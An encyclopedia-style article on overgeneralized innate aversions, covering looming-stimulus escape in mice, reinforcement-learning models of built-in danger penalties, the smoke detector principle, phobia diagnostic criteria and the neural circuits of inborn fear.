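# Overgeneralized innate aversions: phobia-like overcaution in animals and artificial agents

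## What is an innate aversion, and when is it overgeneralized?

An innate aversion is an unlearned tendency, put in place by evolution or a designer, to avoid something. Mice run from shadows that grow overhead, and a cleaning robot may have a built-in rule that keeps it away from stair edges. Such aversions protect against dangers that an individual cannot safely learn about by trial and error, because the first mistake may be fatal. They can also make the individual too cautious. An animal may avoid harmless places, and an artificial agent with a built-in penalty for danger may stop doing its intended work. Research on the problem comes from animal behaviour, clinical psychology and reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from reward.

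### Inborn reactions and learned fears

The mouse's flight from a growing shadow is a clear example of an innate reaction. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put laboratory mice in a box with a screen for a ceiling and an opaque nest in one corner. After ten minutes under plain grey, a black disc appeared above the animal and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of visual angle in a quarter of a second, much as the outline of a diving bird would. Most of the ten mice ran for the nest, three of them in under 250 milliseconds, before the disc had finished growing. The others froze. The mice reacted the first time they saw the disc, so they could not have learned the reaction from the display.

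The trigger was narrow. Mice did not flee within a second from a white disc that grew in the same way, or from a disc that darkened without growing. The black disc had no effect when the screen was under the floor. Mice fled within a second when the disc expanded at 35 degrees per second, fled later at ten times that speed, and did not respond at a tenth of it. An inborn aversion therefore covers a particular range of things before any learning starts. It is somewhat less rigid than a textbook reflex, though. Mice that Yilmaz and Meister tested at Harvard always fled and never froze, while those they tested at Caltech did some of each, and they suspect the housing was responsible. A later paper, *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, reports that mice escaped in 75% of trials when the disc loomed overhead but in only 53% when it loomed from the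 side.

An animal can also be born ready to learn a particular fear. It shows little fear at a first meeting, but one bad experience, or the alarm of a companion, is enough to make it afraid, whereas it would need many more such experiences to fear a neutral object. Animals have a similar bias in learning actions. *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* describes "prepared" behaviours, the ones that fit an inborn tendency, as easier to train. It suggests that such biases may exist because they spare the animal from having to gather some data and work out some of the best actions for itself, both of which can be dangerous when a threat is near.

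People can also learn fears that evolution did not prepare them for, as when some people flinch at the whine of a dentist's drill. Often only the cue is learned. A rat that has learned to fear a tone freezes when it hears it, but the freezing itself is innate. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) treats this kind of learning as a way of extending inborn responses to signals too new for evolution to have included. A learned fear can therefore have the same faults as the inborn response it uses.

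### Pavlovian and instrumental learning

In Pavlovian learning, an individual learns that one event predicts another, and the prediction itself triggers a reaction. *Adolescents exhibit reduced Pavlovian biases on instrumental learning* gives the example of someone who has learned that a car horn often comes just before a crash and may freeze on hearing one. In instrumental learning, the individual learns from consequences which actions bring good results. A cyclist who skids on wet leaves and brakes earlier the next time has learned instrumentally.

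A listener may freeze at the horn even if freezing does no good. Gęsiarz and Crockett illustrate how persistent such responses can be with an experiment on approach. Experimenters pair a signal with food until the animal approaches the signal as well as the food. Then they change the rule so that food arrives only if the animal stays away from the signal. Animals keep approaching the signal for thousands of trials, even though they get no food when they do.

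The same clash arises with threats. *Reframing dopamine* describes tasks in which an animal can escape punishment only by acting soon after a warning, but the warning makes it freeze. In *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, Yamamori and Robinson (2023) model this conflict by adding to the learned value of acting some multiple of how good or bad the situation looks. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that pressing a button has a learned value of −0.1, that sitting still has a value of −0.6 because a shock usually follows, and that the warning light has a value of −0.8. If the multiple is 0.5, pressing comes to −0.5 and the person still presses. If it is 1, pressing comes to −0.9, so the person sits still and usually gets shocked, even though what they have learned about the button is the same. Yamamori and Robinson report that this kind of bias is stronger in people with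 pathological anxiety, especially while they are under threat of a shock.

### The learning agent

Reinforcement learning gives these ideas an exact form. Its basic vocabulary, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lays it out, fits an animal as well as a program, so take a deer that drinks at a stream. A *state* is the situation the deer is in, such as standing on the bank. An *action* is something it can do there, such as drinking or walking off. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens, say +2 for a drink and −10 for an attack by a wolf. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *return* is the total reward from some moment on, with later rewards usually discounted:

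G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it comes after fifteen steps and for 0.84 after seventeen. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. *Exploration* means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. It may reduce reward in the short term, but it is the only way for the agent to discover that its current estimate is wrong.

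Agents have to estimate values from experience. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats temporal-difference learning as one of the two foundations of the field, the other being Monte Carlo methods, which wait for the final outcome before they correct an estimate. Temporal-difference learning corrects it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the state the agent was in, r is the reward it got on leaving that state, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the state it reached. The term in brackets is the surprise, or how much better or worse things went than the old estimate implied. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the surprise that goes into the new estimate.

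Suppose the deer values the bank at 2, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. A wolf attacks (r = −10) and the deer escapes into a thicket worth 1. The surprise is −10 + 0.9 − 2 = −11.1, and half of it is −5.55, so the value of the bank drops to −3.55. If the deer went back, drank in peace (r = 2) and walked to the same thicket, the value would rise to about −0.33. A second such visit would raise it to about 1.29, undoing most of the damage. But a deer that always picks the option with the highest value has no reason to make those visits, and without them the value stays at −3.55.

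Psychologists use nearly the same rule for fear. In the version that Yamamori and Robinson describe, a shock counts as −1 and there is no later reward to consider. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first shock after a tone lowers the tone's value from 0 to −0.3, and the second lowers it to −0.51. If the tone then keeps coming without the shock, its value climbs back towards zero. In the model, this is extinction, the weakening of a learned fear.

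A designer can place an aversion at several points in such an agent, and the choice affects how easily experience can correct it. A low starting value for stream banks is the mildest option, since ordinary visits will raise it. A penalty subtracted from the reward at every bank is much harder to correct, because the agent registers it as a real loss on each visit, whether or not a wolf is there. The aversion can also be placed in the penalty weight, which sets how much predicted danger counts against reward. The bluntest method is a fixed reaction that overrides the policy whenever certain conditions hold. Gęsiarz and Crockett note that no one can list every situation in advance, so a preprogrammed response has to follow a general rule, which will sooner or later fail in some case.

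An animal's fear and an agent's penalty both make dangerous choices less likely. Comparing them by this function implies nothing about whether the agent feels anything, and words such as "fear" and "aversion" refer only to the function when they describe a program.

### Three faults

An aversion is overgeneralized when it spreads to situations that do not carry the danger it exists to prevent. Suppose a wolf attacks a deer at one bend in a stream, where willows grow close to the water, and the deer then avoids every stream it comes across. At least three different faults could cause this, alone or together.

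The aversion may cover too much. The danger lay in the willows, which can hide a wolf, but the deer avoids running water in general, including a shallow ford in open grass where it would see a wolf from far off. An observer could measure how far the aversion spreads by recording how often the deer turns back from streams less and less like the original one. The resulting curve is called a generalization gradient, and for this deer it falls too slowly. In an artificial agent, the cause may simply be a missing feature. If the agent's description of a state includes "water nearby" but leaves out "cover nearby", one attack lowers the value it assigns to every bank.

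The aversion may also give the danger too much weight. Imagine a deer that can tell the streams apart and correctly estimates that a wolf attacks once in a thousand visits to the open ford. With the rewards above, that risk lowers the expected reward by 0.01 per visit, while the drink adds 2. But if a penalty weight of 500 multiplies the danger, the 0.01 becomes 5 and the deer goes thirsty. Here the avoidance has spread to occasions when the danger is real but negligible.

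An aversion can also fail to weaken with evidence. The wolves leave the valley, and a year later the deer still avoids the water. It may never go near enough to learn that they are gone, which is the trap in the arithmetic above. Or it may watch the rest of the herd drink unharmed every evening and still turn back. Exploration would help in the first case but not in the second.

The deer goes thirsty in every version, so counting the streams it avoids doesn't identify the fault. Changing the stream shows how broad the aversion is, and changing how thirsty the deer is shows how strongly the aversion weighs. Getting the deer to the water safely a few times and watching what it does next shows whether the aversion weakens. The faults also need different repairs. Sharper perception doesn't help a deer that already sees the difference between willows and open grass. Reducing the weight of danger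 for a deer that fears all water would get it to drink at the ford again, but might also make it careless at the willows, where the aversion was right.

### False alarms and phobias

A false alarm is a defensive response made when no danger is present, and on its own it proves none of these faults. Every flight from the looming disc that Yilmaz and Meister recorded was a false alarm, because the disc was only an image on a monitor, but it would be odd to call the mice defective for that. As Gęsiarz and Crockett argue, a missed threat could mean death while a needless startle only uses energy, so broad triggers may have served animals better than accurate ones. How many false alarms are worth having depends on how much harm they do and how much they prevent. The harm they do is not always trivial. The looming disc also stopped the mice from rearing up to explore. Overcaution is avoidance that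 does more harm than it prevents over all the situations an individual meets, so one needless flight or one lucky escape is not enough to show whether an individual is overcautious.

Clinicians face a version of this problem when they have to decide whether a person's fear is a disorder. A jump at the sight of a harmless spider is not enough for a diagnosis of specific phobia, the disorder in which a person fears a particular object or situation such as dogs, heights or injections. SAMHSA's *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes* (2016), from the US agency for substance abuse and mental health, sets out the criteria of the fifth edition of the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, beside those of the fourth. Under DSM-5 the object almost always provokes immediate fear, and the person avoids it or endures it with intense fear. Three further conditions separate the phobia from ordinary caution:

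- *Disproportion*: the fear exceeds the actual danger, taking the person's social and cultural setting into account.
- *Persistence*: the fear, anxiety or avoidance typically lasts six months or more.
- *Impairment*: it causes clinically significant distress, or impairs social life, work or some other important area.

The clinician must also rule out other disorders that would explain the fear better. DSM-IV required that the person recognize the fear as excessive. DSM-5 dropped this requirement, so someone who believes that every dog is deadly can now qualify for the diagnosis.

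The World Health Organization's definition, ICD-11's *6B03 Specific phobia* (2026), likewise requires fear out of proportion to actual danger and significant distress or impairment, but puts the duration at "at least several months". Domschke and Zwanzger (2025), in *Taxonomy of anxiety disorders*, add that judging proportion has to take into account a person's normal living conditions. Constant alertness to snakes may be disproportionate in a city flat but reasonable on a farm with vipers. They also write that the fear no longer has to be excessive, only disproportionate, although the ICD-11 definition still contains the word "excessive".

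These criteria partly overlap with the three faults. Persistence corresponds fairly well to an aversion that fails to weaken. Disproportion includes both a fear that covers too much and a fear that is given too much weight. A clinician may have little need to separate these, but an engineer does. Distress has no counterpart in the functional comparison with an agent. Neither manual includes the origin of the fear in its definition, so a diagnosis doesn't establish whether the person was born with the fear, was born ready to learn it, or learned it without any such predisposition.

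Caution can be hard to tell from disorder even with diagnostic criteria. In the field study *Anxiety and Fear-Related Disorders in the ICD-11*, clinicians from around the world diagnosed standardized case descriptions using either the ICD-11 guidelines or the older ICD-10 ones. Those using ICD-11 identified specific phobia more accurately, but clinicians had difficulty telling disorder from normal anxiety in cases just below the diagnostic threshold.

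## Why would a well-designed aversion misfire so often?

Clinicians find borderline cases hard partly because even a defence that works properly produces many false alarms. One can calculate roughly how many from the probability of a threat and the harm done by a false alarm or a missed threat. The first question, though, is why an animal or a program would have an aversion it never learned.

An animal can't always learn about a danger from experience, because its first mistake may be fatal and its life may be too short to meet a rare danger. Suppose a wolf attacks on one in every thousand visits to a stream lined with willows. A deer that drinks there 500 times has a 61% chance of never meeting a wolf, in which case its experience will give it no reason to fear the willows. Over many generations, though, there are enough attacks that deer born with some wariness of thick cover leave more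 young. Natural selection can therefore produce a wariness of dangers too rare for a single deer to learn about.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of what to build in as an optimization problem. The reward signal that drives an animal's learning comes from inside the animal, so evolution can shape it, and it need not match what evolution selects for. That is fitness, or roughly how many offspring the animal leaves. The task is to find the reward that leads to the highest fitness when a particular kind of agent learns from it. A later paper with Jonathan Sorg, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

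r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], with M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here A is the agent, with its senses, memory and learning method fixed, and A(r) is that agent when it learns from the reward function r. M is an environment drawn at random from a distribution P. The agent's life in M produces a history h, whose fitness is F(h). E is the average over environments and over chance events within each. R is the set of reward functions the agent could have, and r* is the one with the highest average fitness. Because R includes a function that rewards only fitness, r* can never do worse than that function, and it can do much better.

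One of the 2009 experiments produced something very like an innate aversion. The agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Food stays in one corner and water in another throughout a life, but the corners change between lives. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a built-in penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Only a narrow range of thirst penalties did better than the best reward function without one. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent kept its thirst low but ate too little.

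The best reward also depends on the agent's limitations. In a foraging experiment from the later paper, a simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that it can see only on reaching it. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans as though its current observation told it everything relevant, so it keeps expecting food where it found food before. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and averaged 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random averaged 60.5. With the best reward function, which gave most weight to doing things the bird had not done recently, it averaged 408.7. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for the agent's limitations. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood the world would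 do best by simply valuing descendants. Built-in preferences for things like food are useful to agents that lack this understanding.

A reward can therefore be the best on average and still be wrong where a particular individual lives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aversion to thick cover adds 100 units to a deer's fitness in a valley with wolves and subtracts 4 in a valley without them. If one valley in ten has wolves, the aversion adds 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 4 = 6.4 units on average. Selection will favour it, although nine deer in ten would be better off without it.

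The nine deer in valleys without wolves could unlearn the aversion if it were only a low starting value, or one of the "shaping" rewards that Singh and colleagues discuss, which work in the same way and leave the best policy unchanged. An aversion of that kind would fade over several hundred safe drinks, which is fine in those nine valleys but could be fatal in the tenth. When a danger is both rare and lethal, an aversion that resists evidence may therefore be worth having, even though its persistence looks like a fault in a safe valley.

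### Letting the values evolve

In work published in 1991, before Singh and colleagues searched for good rewards by trying them one after another, David Ackley and Michael Littman let rewards evolve in a simulated population. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe the design in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. Agents move about a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and each has two small neural networks. The evaluation network scores how good the current situation is, using inherited weights that never change during life. The action network chooses where to move. It starts with inherited weights but learns from changes in the evaluation score from one step to the next. An agent born with a low score for "predator nearby" will therefore learn to avoid predators without needing to be attacked first. The simulation uses no external measure of fitness. Agents that eat enough reproduce,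 with mutations, and the others die.

Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest before going extinct, followed closely by those that only learned. Those that only evolved died out much sooner. Early on, the genes for valuing nearby food stayed fairly constant while the starting weights for action varied. Later, the starting weights stayed fairly constant and the genes for valuing food varied, because the agents were born approaching food and no longer needed to value it in order to learn to approach it. An aversion could plausibly persist in the same way, as an inborn reaction, after the evaluation that once taught it has drifted.

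Ackley and Littman published no code, learning rates or statistical tests, so it was hard to know how much weight to put on their ranking. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran each type of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps. Neural agents with both evolution and learning lasted 1,075 steps on average, those with learning alone 1,015, and those with evolution alone 837. This matches the original ranking, but agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps, longer than those with evolution alone. Adding evolution to learning increased survival time by only about 6%. That gain can't be credited to inherited values alone, because the agents also inherited their starting behaviour. Runs this short may also give evolution too little time. The simulation is suggestive evidence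 that inborn values give learners a small benefit.

### The smoke detector principle

An aversion can also suit its environment perfectly and still go off, most of the time, when nothing is there. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, after a device that people put up with even though burnt toast sets it off. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, derives it by comparing two costs. Suppose an impala hears a noise behind a bush. Fleeing costs C, whether or not a lion made the noise, and it protects the impala completely. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion and H if there is one. If p is the probability of a lion, staying costs pH on average, so the impala should flee whenever C < pH, or

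p > C/H

In Nesse's example, an impala burns 100 calories by fleeing and loses the equivalent of 10,000 if a lion attacks, so it should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%.

Nesse then writes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but that is true only of responses to noises right at the threshold. The impala also flees from louder noises, which are more likely to come from a lion, so false alarms must make up less than 99% of all its flights. Nesse puts it more carefully in a longer paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, where an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a flight, and 999 flights in 1,000 are false alarms "at this response threshold".

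The proportion over all flights depends on how common lions are and how well the impala can tell their noises from others. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, combines these with how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose one noise in 1,000 comes from a lion, and the loudness of harmless noises and of lion noises follows two bell curves of the same width, with averages two standard deviations apart. This distance is called d′, so d′ = 2.

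Before the impala takes loudness into account, the odds that a lion made the noise are 1 to 999. To raise the probability to 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, the noise must have a loudness that a lion is about 10.1 times (999/99) as likely to produce as a harmless source is. With d′ = 2, that loudness is 2.16 standard deviations above the average harmless noise, and the impala should flee from anything louder. The chance of a lion is 1% at this threshold and 29% at four standard deviations above the harmless average.

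The table shows what happens over 100,000 noises, 100 of them from lions, for this impala and for one with sharper hearing (d′ = 3).

| | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lions that the impala flees from | 44 of 100 | 77 of 100 |
| Harmless noises that it flees from | 1,553 of 99,900 | 1,158 of 99,900 |
| Share of flights that are false alarms | 97% | 94% |
| Calories lost to flights and attacks | 722,000 | 356,000 |

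An impala that never fled would lose 1,000,000 calories and one that fled every time would lose 10,000,000, so both animals in the table are doing well, even though nearly all their flights are false alarms. The impala with d′ = 2 also ignores more than half the lions, because lions are so rare that fleeing the quieter ones would mean also fleeing thousands of harmless noises. Its alarms are 97% false, yet it sits still through 98% of harmless noises, so a high proportion of false alarms doesn't show that an animal is jumpy.

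Sharper hearing halves the losses in the table, mostly because the impala misses fewer lions. Nesse plays down this kind of improvement in the longer paper. In one example there, one cue in ten signals danger, and the danger does 1,000 times as much harm as responding does. Raising d′ from 2 to 4 lowers the false share of alarms from 89% to 65%, which Nesse calls only a little better. But Nesse overlooks that the best threshold also moves. With the new threshold, the animal responds to about 21% of harmless cues, down from 91%. Better information can spare an animal much useless fear even when most of its remaining alarms are false.

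### Biased action and biased belief

Martie Haselton and David Buss applied similar reasoning to human judgement in their error management theory in 2000. When one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other, the theory predicts that selection will favour a bias towards the less harmful one. Their best-known example is men's tendency to read ambiguous behaviour by women as sexual interest. They argue that, for men in the evolutionary past, missing a sexual opportunity reduced reproductive success more than being rebuffed did. Johnson (2013) argues that the theory's conditions are less restrictive than they look, since people rarely know probabilities exactly and two outcomes are seldom equally harmful.

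When missing a threat does more harm than a false alarm, an animal is justified in acting as if danger were likely, but it is less clear that it is justified in believing so. An impala that correctly put the chance of a lion at 2% should still run, and one that wrongly put it at 60% would run too, so a researcher would have to measure the estimate separately from the action to find a biased belief. Biased beliefs and biased actions also call for different remedies. Accident statistics may help someone who overestimates the danger of flying, but hearing them again would do little for someone who already knows them and still finds the remaining risk unbearable.

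### Where the argument weakens

Nesse's simplest case assumes that the response protects completely, but few responses do. The longer paper replaces H with the harm that the response averts. If fleeing only halves the damage of an attack, it averts 5,000 calories, and the threshold rises from 1% to 2%. With d′ = 2, the impala would flee about 640 times in 100,000 noises, down from about 1,600. A response that averts no harm isn't justified at any probability of danger, so the principle doesn't justify freezing at a car horn when freezing leaves a person just as likely to be hit.

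Many defences, such as pain and anxiety, also vary in strength, and it may be impossible to get the level exactly right. Nesse sketches a case in which the harm from the defence itself rises steadily with its level L, as 0.05 × L, while the harm it fails to prevent falls quickly at first and then slowly, as 1/(L + 0.1). Total harm is lowest at about L = 4.4. A level three units too low raises the total by 69%, but a level three units too high raises it by only 14%. An imprecise system should therefore aim somewhat high. However, the safer direction has to be worked out for each defence. For fever it can be better to aim low, because seizures become likely above a certain temperature, which makes too much far worse than too little.

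In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) raise the most serious objection to both the smoke detector principle and error management theory. Animals make these decisions repeatedly, but the standard calculation treats each noise as if it were the only one. It predicts that animals should flee more readily where predators are more common. Trimmer and colleagues model an animal that uses one unit of energy per step and gains two if it forages. It dies if it forages when a predator is present or if it runs out of energy, and it breeds if its reserves reach ten. When they raised the probability of danger from 0.05 to 0.1 and then to 0.2, the best threshold for fleeing rose, meaning the animal should flee less readily.

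Fleeing only postpones a meal, which the animal must make up later at the same risk and with less energy in reserve. In a world where danger is present 10% of the time, an animal with five units of energy drops to four if it flees and has an 86% chance of eventually breeding. If it forages safely, it rises to six units and has a 90% chance. In a very dangerous world, an animal that fled from every suspicious noise would starve.

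The reversal disappears if fleeing doesn't use up reserves, and an animal should still wait if the danger is likely to pass soon. When Trimmer and colleagues added a background risk of death that the animal could not control, rising danger first favored more fleeing, then less. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (Turner, Spike and Magrath, 2023) reaches a compatible result with a different model, in which very heavy predation can select against responding to other species' alarm calls because prey cannot flee all the time. There is also some evidence from real animals. In an experiment that Trimmer and colleagues cite, cichlid fish with a history of high background risk reacted less intensely to alarm cues than other cichlids did.

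If danger is lasting and a person still has to work, shop and sleep, the best response may be to react to fewer signs of it. This is consistent with the claim that a good defence gives many false alarms, but it undermines the common inference that constant alarm must therefore be a sensible response to a dangerous life.

Alarms can also distort the information an animal uses to set its alarm threshold. The calculation counts the 100 calories the impala burns by fleeing but not what it would have learned by staying. Worse, an animal may treat its own alarm as evidence of danger. Nesse suggests that this happens in panic disorder, when people respond to a panic attack as though they had met a real danger and so become more prone to further attacks. Suppose a few false alarms lead the impala to act as if lions made one noise in 100 instead of one in 1,000. With d′ = 2, its best threshold drops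 from 2.16 to 1 standard deviation above the average harmless noise, and the share of harmless noises that make it flee rises from 1.6% to 16%. If it also counts each of those flights as evidence of lions, the threshold falls again. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, see the same weakness in pain, which becomes easier to trigger after repeated injury. They speculate that the body has further mechanisms to stop the loop and that chronic pain may arise when these fail.

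### When the environment changes

A threshold that suited the ancestral environment may be badly wrong in a new one, which biologists call a mismatch. Suppose the lions nearly die out, so that only one noise in 100,000 comes from a lion, but the impala keeps its old threshold. It still flees from about 1,555 harmless noises in 100,000. Fleeing this often uses about 155,000 calories and prevents an average loss of about 4,400 calories from attacks. In the old environment, fleeing used 160,000 calories and prevented a loss of 438,000. The impala hears and reacts as it did before, but it is now overcautious. With a threshold reset for the new odds, it would flee about once in 240,000 noises.

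Nesse gives several human examples. Many people with snake phobia live in cities and rarely see snakes, so they never learn which ones are harmless. Modern life lets someone who has had panic attacks stay indoors for weeks, which ancestral life presumably did not allow. The body's response to heart failure is similar. When a failing heart moves too little blood, the resulting change in pressure makes the kidneys retain fluid, which worsens the condition. In the past, such a change almost always meant dehydration, so retaining fluid was the right response.

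These accounts are plausible but hard to test, because the ancestral side of the comparison is mostly guesswork. Nesse and Schulkin say studies of pain among hunter-gatherers would be valuable for this reason. The comparison is much easier for a program, because its designer can usually look up the environments that shaped it.

### A costly optimum or a disorder?

The proportion of false alarms is not enough to distinguish a well-adjusted aversion from an excessive one. It was 97% for the well-adjusted impala and over 99.9% for the same animal once the lions had gone, but it would be about 98% even after a perfect adjustment to the new odds. An aversion is excessive if its alarms do more harm than they prevent. Judging this requires knowing how much harm would have followed without the alarms, and the defence prevents anyone from observing that.

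Removing a defence is one way to test whether it is needed, and medicine has some experience of this. People born without the ability to feel pain accumulate injuries and tend to die early. Nesse and Schulkin also report that patients with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to wear out their joints faster. Yet painkillers usually do no harm, as one would expect if most pain is either a false alarm or stronger than necessary, so one safe dose is little evidence that pain is unnecessary in general.

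A more practical test is to change something that should affect the alarms and see whether it does. A well-adjusted defence should go off less when the cues become clearer, when responding requires giving up more, or when the response stops helping. Some animals pass tests of this sort. Turner and colleagues describe hornbills that react to monkeys' alarm calls for crowned eagles, which hunt both species, but not to their calls for leopards, which rarely threaten hornbills. If a person's fear stays the same in good light and in bad, or grows after each false alarm, a disorder is more likely. Varying the level of danger is trickier because, as Trimmer and colleagues showed, the right response to more danger is sometimes less fear.

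Without such tests, one can use the smoke detector principle to justify almost any fear by imagining a large enough harm. Nesse reports finding no measurements, for any biological defence, of how far cues of real danger overlap with harmless ones, so the claim that ordinary human anxiety is close to optimal rests on analogy and on calculations like the one above. The principle can also suggest that a precaution is not worthwhile. For example, Nesse doubts the value of banning parking beside fire hydrants, because the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a particular day is below 1 in 100,000.

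Even a well-designed fear might be worth treating. Natural selection favours reproduction, and the fear threshold that best serves reproduction can still make a person miserable. Nesse warns doctors against using the theory as a reason to withhold treatment, because much of the suffering that defences cause is unnecessary in the particular instance.

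## How do inborn fears become phobias?

Researchers have traced most of the brain pathway behind the mouse's inborn reaction to a growing shadow, but human phobias are harder to explain. Psychologists disagree about whether people with a phobia of snakes or heights were born with the fear, were born ready to learn it, or learned it as they might have learned to fear anything else.

### How a shadow makes a mouse run

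The reaction starts in the eye. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* describes the VG3 amacrine cell in the mouse retina, which responds strongly to a looming shape but not to related kinds of motion. It excites two types of ganglion cell, the cells that carry signals out of the eye. One of them, the transient OFF-alpha cell, relays looming signals to the brain, according to *Molecular mechanism establishing the OFF pathway in vision*. This cell responds to darkening, which would explain why a white disc had so little effect on the mice Yilmaz and Meister tested. Movement in the background suppresses the other type, the W3 cell, and those mice did flee less often when a pattern drifted behind the black disc.

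The signal goes from the eye to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where the path divides. In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed the disc to 58 male mice that had never seen it. Forty-four (76%) ran and then froze for 28 seconds on average, while the other 14 froze at once, for 21 seconds. Both reactions began after about 160 milliseconds. Two largely separate groups of cells in the colliculus carry the signal onward, one to a small midbrain cluster called the parabigeminal nucleus and the other to part of the thalamus. Activating the first pathway made mice run and then freeze, while activating the second made them only freeze. When Shang and colleagues shut down either destination, the behaviour produced by the other pathway took over.

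Other laboratories report slower reactions, partly because they time a different event. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, the median latency for an overhead disc was 0.45 seconds, measured until the mouse reached 40 centimetres per second. *Retinal Electrical Synapses Prime Neighbor Cells to Amplify Looming Related Threat Signals* reports an average of 0.53 seconds in mice chosen because they fled consistently.

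The freezing pathway continues from the thalamus to the amygdala, a region involved in many kinds of fear. In *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2015) used light to switch on cells in the colliculus of mice that had no disc in view. The mice froze for 57 seconds on average, but none froze while a drug silenced the amygdala. The signal took about 13 milliseconds to reach the amygdala. When Wei and colleagues repeated the stimulation, the cells in the colliculus responded as strongly as before, but the amygdala responded less and the mice froze for less time. The fear therefore faded further along the pathway, after the cells that detect the threat.

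Escape uses a more direct path, from the colliculus straight to the periaqueductal grey, a deeper midbrain region that starts the run (*Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*). Cells there determine both whether the mouse escapes and how vigorously (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024, *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*).

Evolution can adjust this last stage without touching the detector. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, compared two closely related species of deer mice, one from dense vegetation and one from open fields. They varied how dark the disc was against its background:

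| Contrast of the disc | Dense-vegetation species that escaped | Open-field species that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10 of 27 | 12 of 41 |
| 72% | 24 of 25 | 6 of 28 |
| 100% | 25 of 27 | 22 of 32 |

Cells in the superior colliculus were equally sensitive to contrast in both species, so the open-field mice evidently saw the disc, but they needed about twice as much threat as the dense-vegetation mice before they stopped freezing and ran. When Baier and colleagues reduced activity in the periaqueductal grey of the dense-vegetation mice, those mice delayed their escape as long as the open-field mice did. Two animals can therefore inherit the same ability to detect a danger but respond to it very differently.

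Inborn fears can also be incomplete at birth. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, 12 mice were tested at 16 days old, only a few days after their eyes opened. Only one fled from the disc, although some of the others froze. An inborn fear can produce learned ones. For example, a rat that meets a cat will afterwards fear the place where they met. *The neural circuits of innate fear* (Silva, Gross and Gräff, 2016) reviews evidence that the immediate reactions to predators, rivals and pain use separate circuits, but that all three seem to feed into a common memory system.

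### Seligman's four claims

In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweet water accompanied by flashes and noise. They then made some of the rats sick and shocked others. The sick rats learned to avoid the sweet taste but not the flashes and noise, while the shocked rats learned to avoid the flashes and noise but not the taste. All the rats had met the same combination of cues, so they must already have been more ready to connect some causes with some effects.

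Martin Seligman applied this idea to phobias. Seligman (2016), in *Phobias and Preparedness*, a paper first published in 1971, argues that phobias differ in four ways from the fears that experimenters create by pairing a tone or a light with a shock:

- Phobias concern a limited set of things, while a laboratory animal can supposedly learn to fear any signal.
- A person often acquires a phobia from a single experience.
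- Phobias are very slow to extinguish, while laboratory fears extinguish quickly.
- Arguments and information seem to have little effect on them.

Seligman's preparedness theory holds that people inherit a readiness to learn fears of things that threatened their ancestors. This would explain why phobias of snakes and heights are common while phobias of electrical outlets are rare, though outlets may be at least as likely to hurt someone today. The theory's claims about how easily these fears are learned and how slowly they fade need separate tests, because a person might learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers and still lose both fears at the same speed.

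### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

The best evidence for selectivity comes from monkeys. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, used laboratory-reared monkeys that had no experience of snakes or flowers, a control that is impossible with human adults. They filmed two other monkeys reacting in terror to a snake, then edited the film so that the same reaction seemed to be caused by either a toy snake or artificial flowers.

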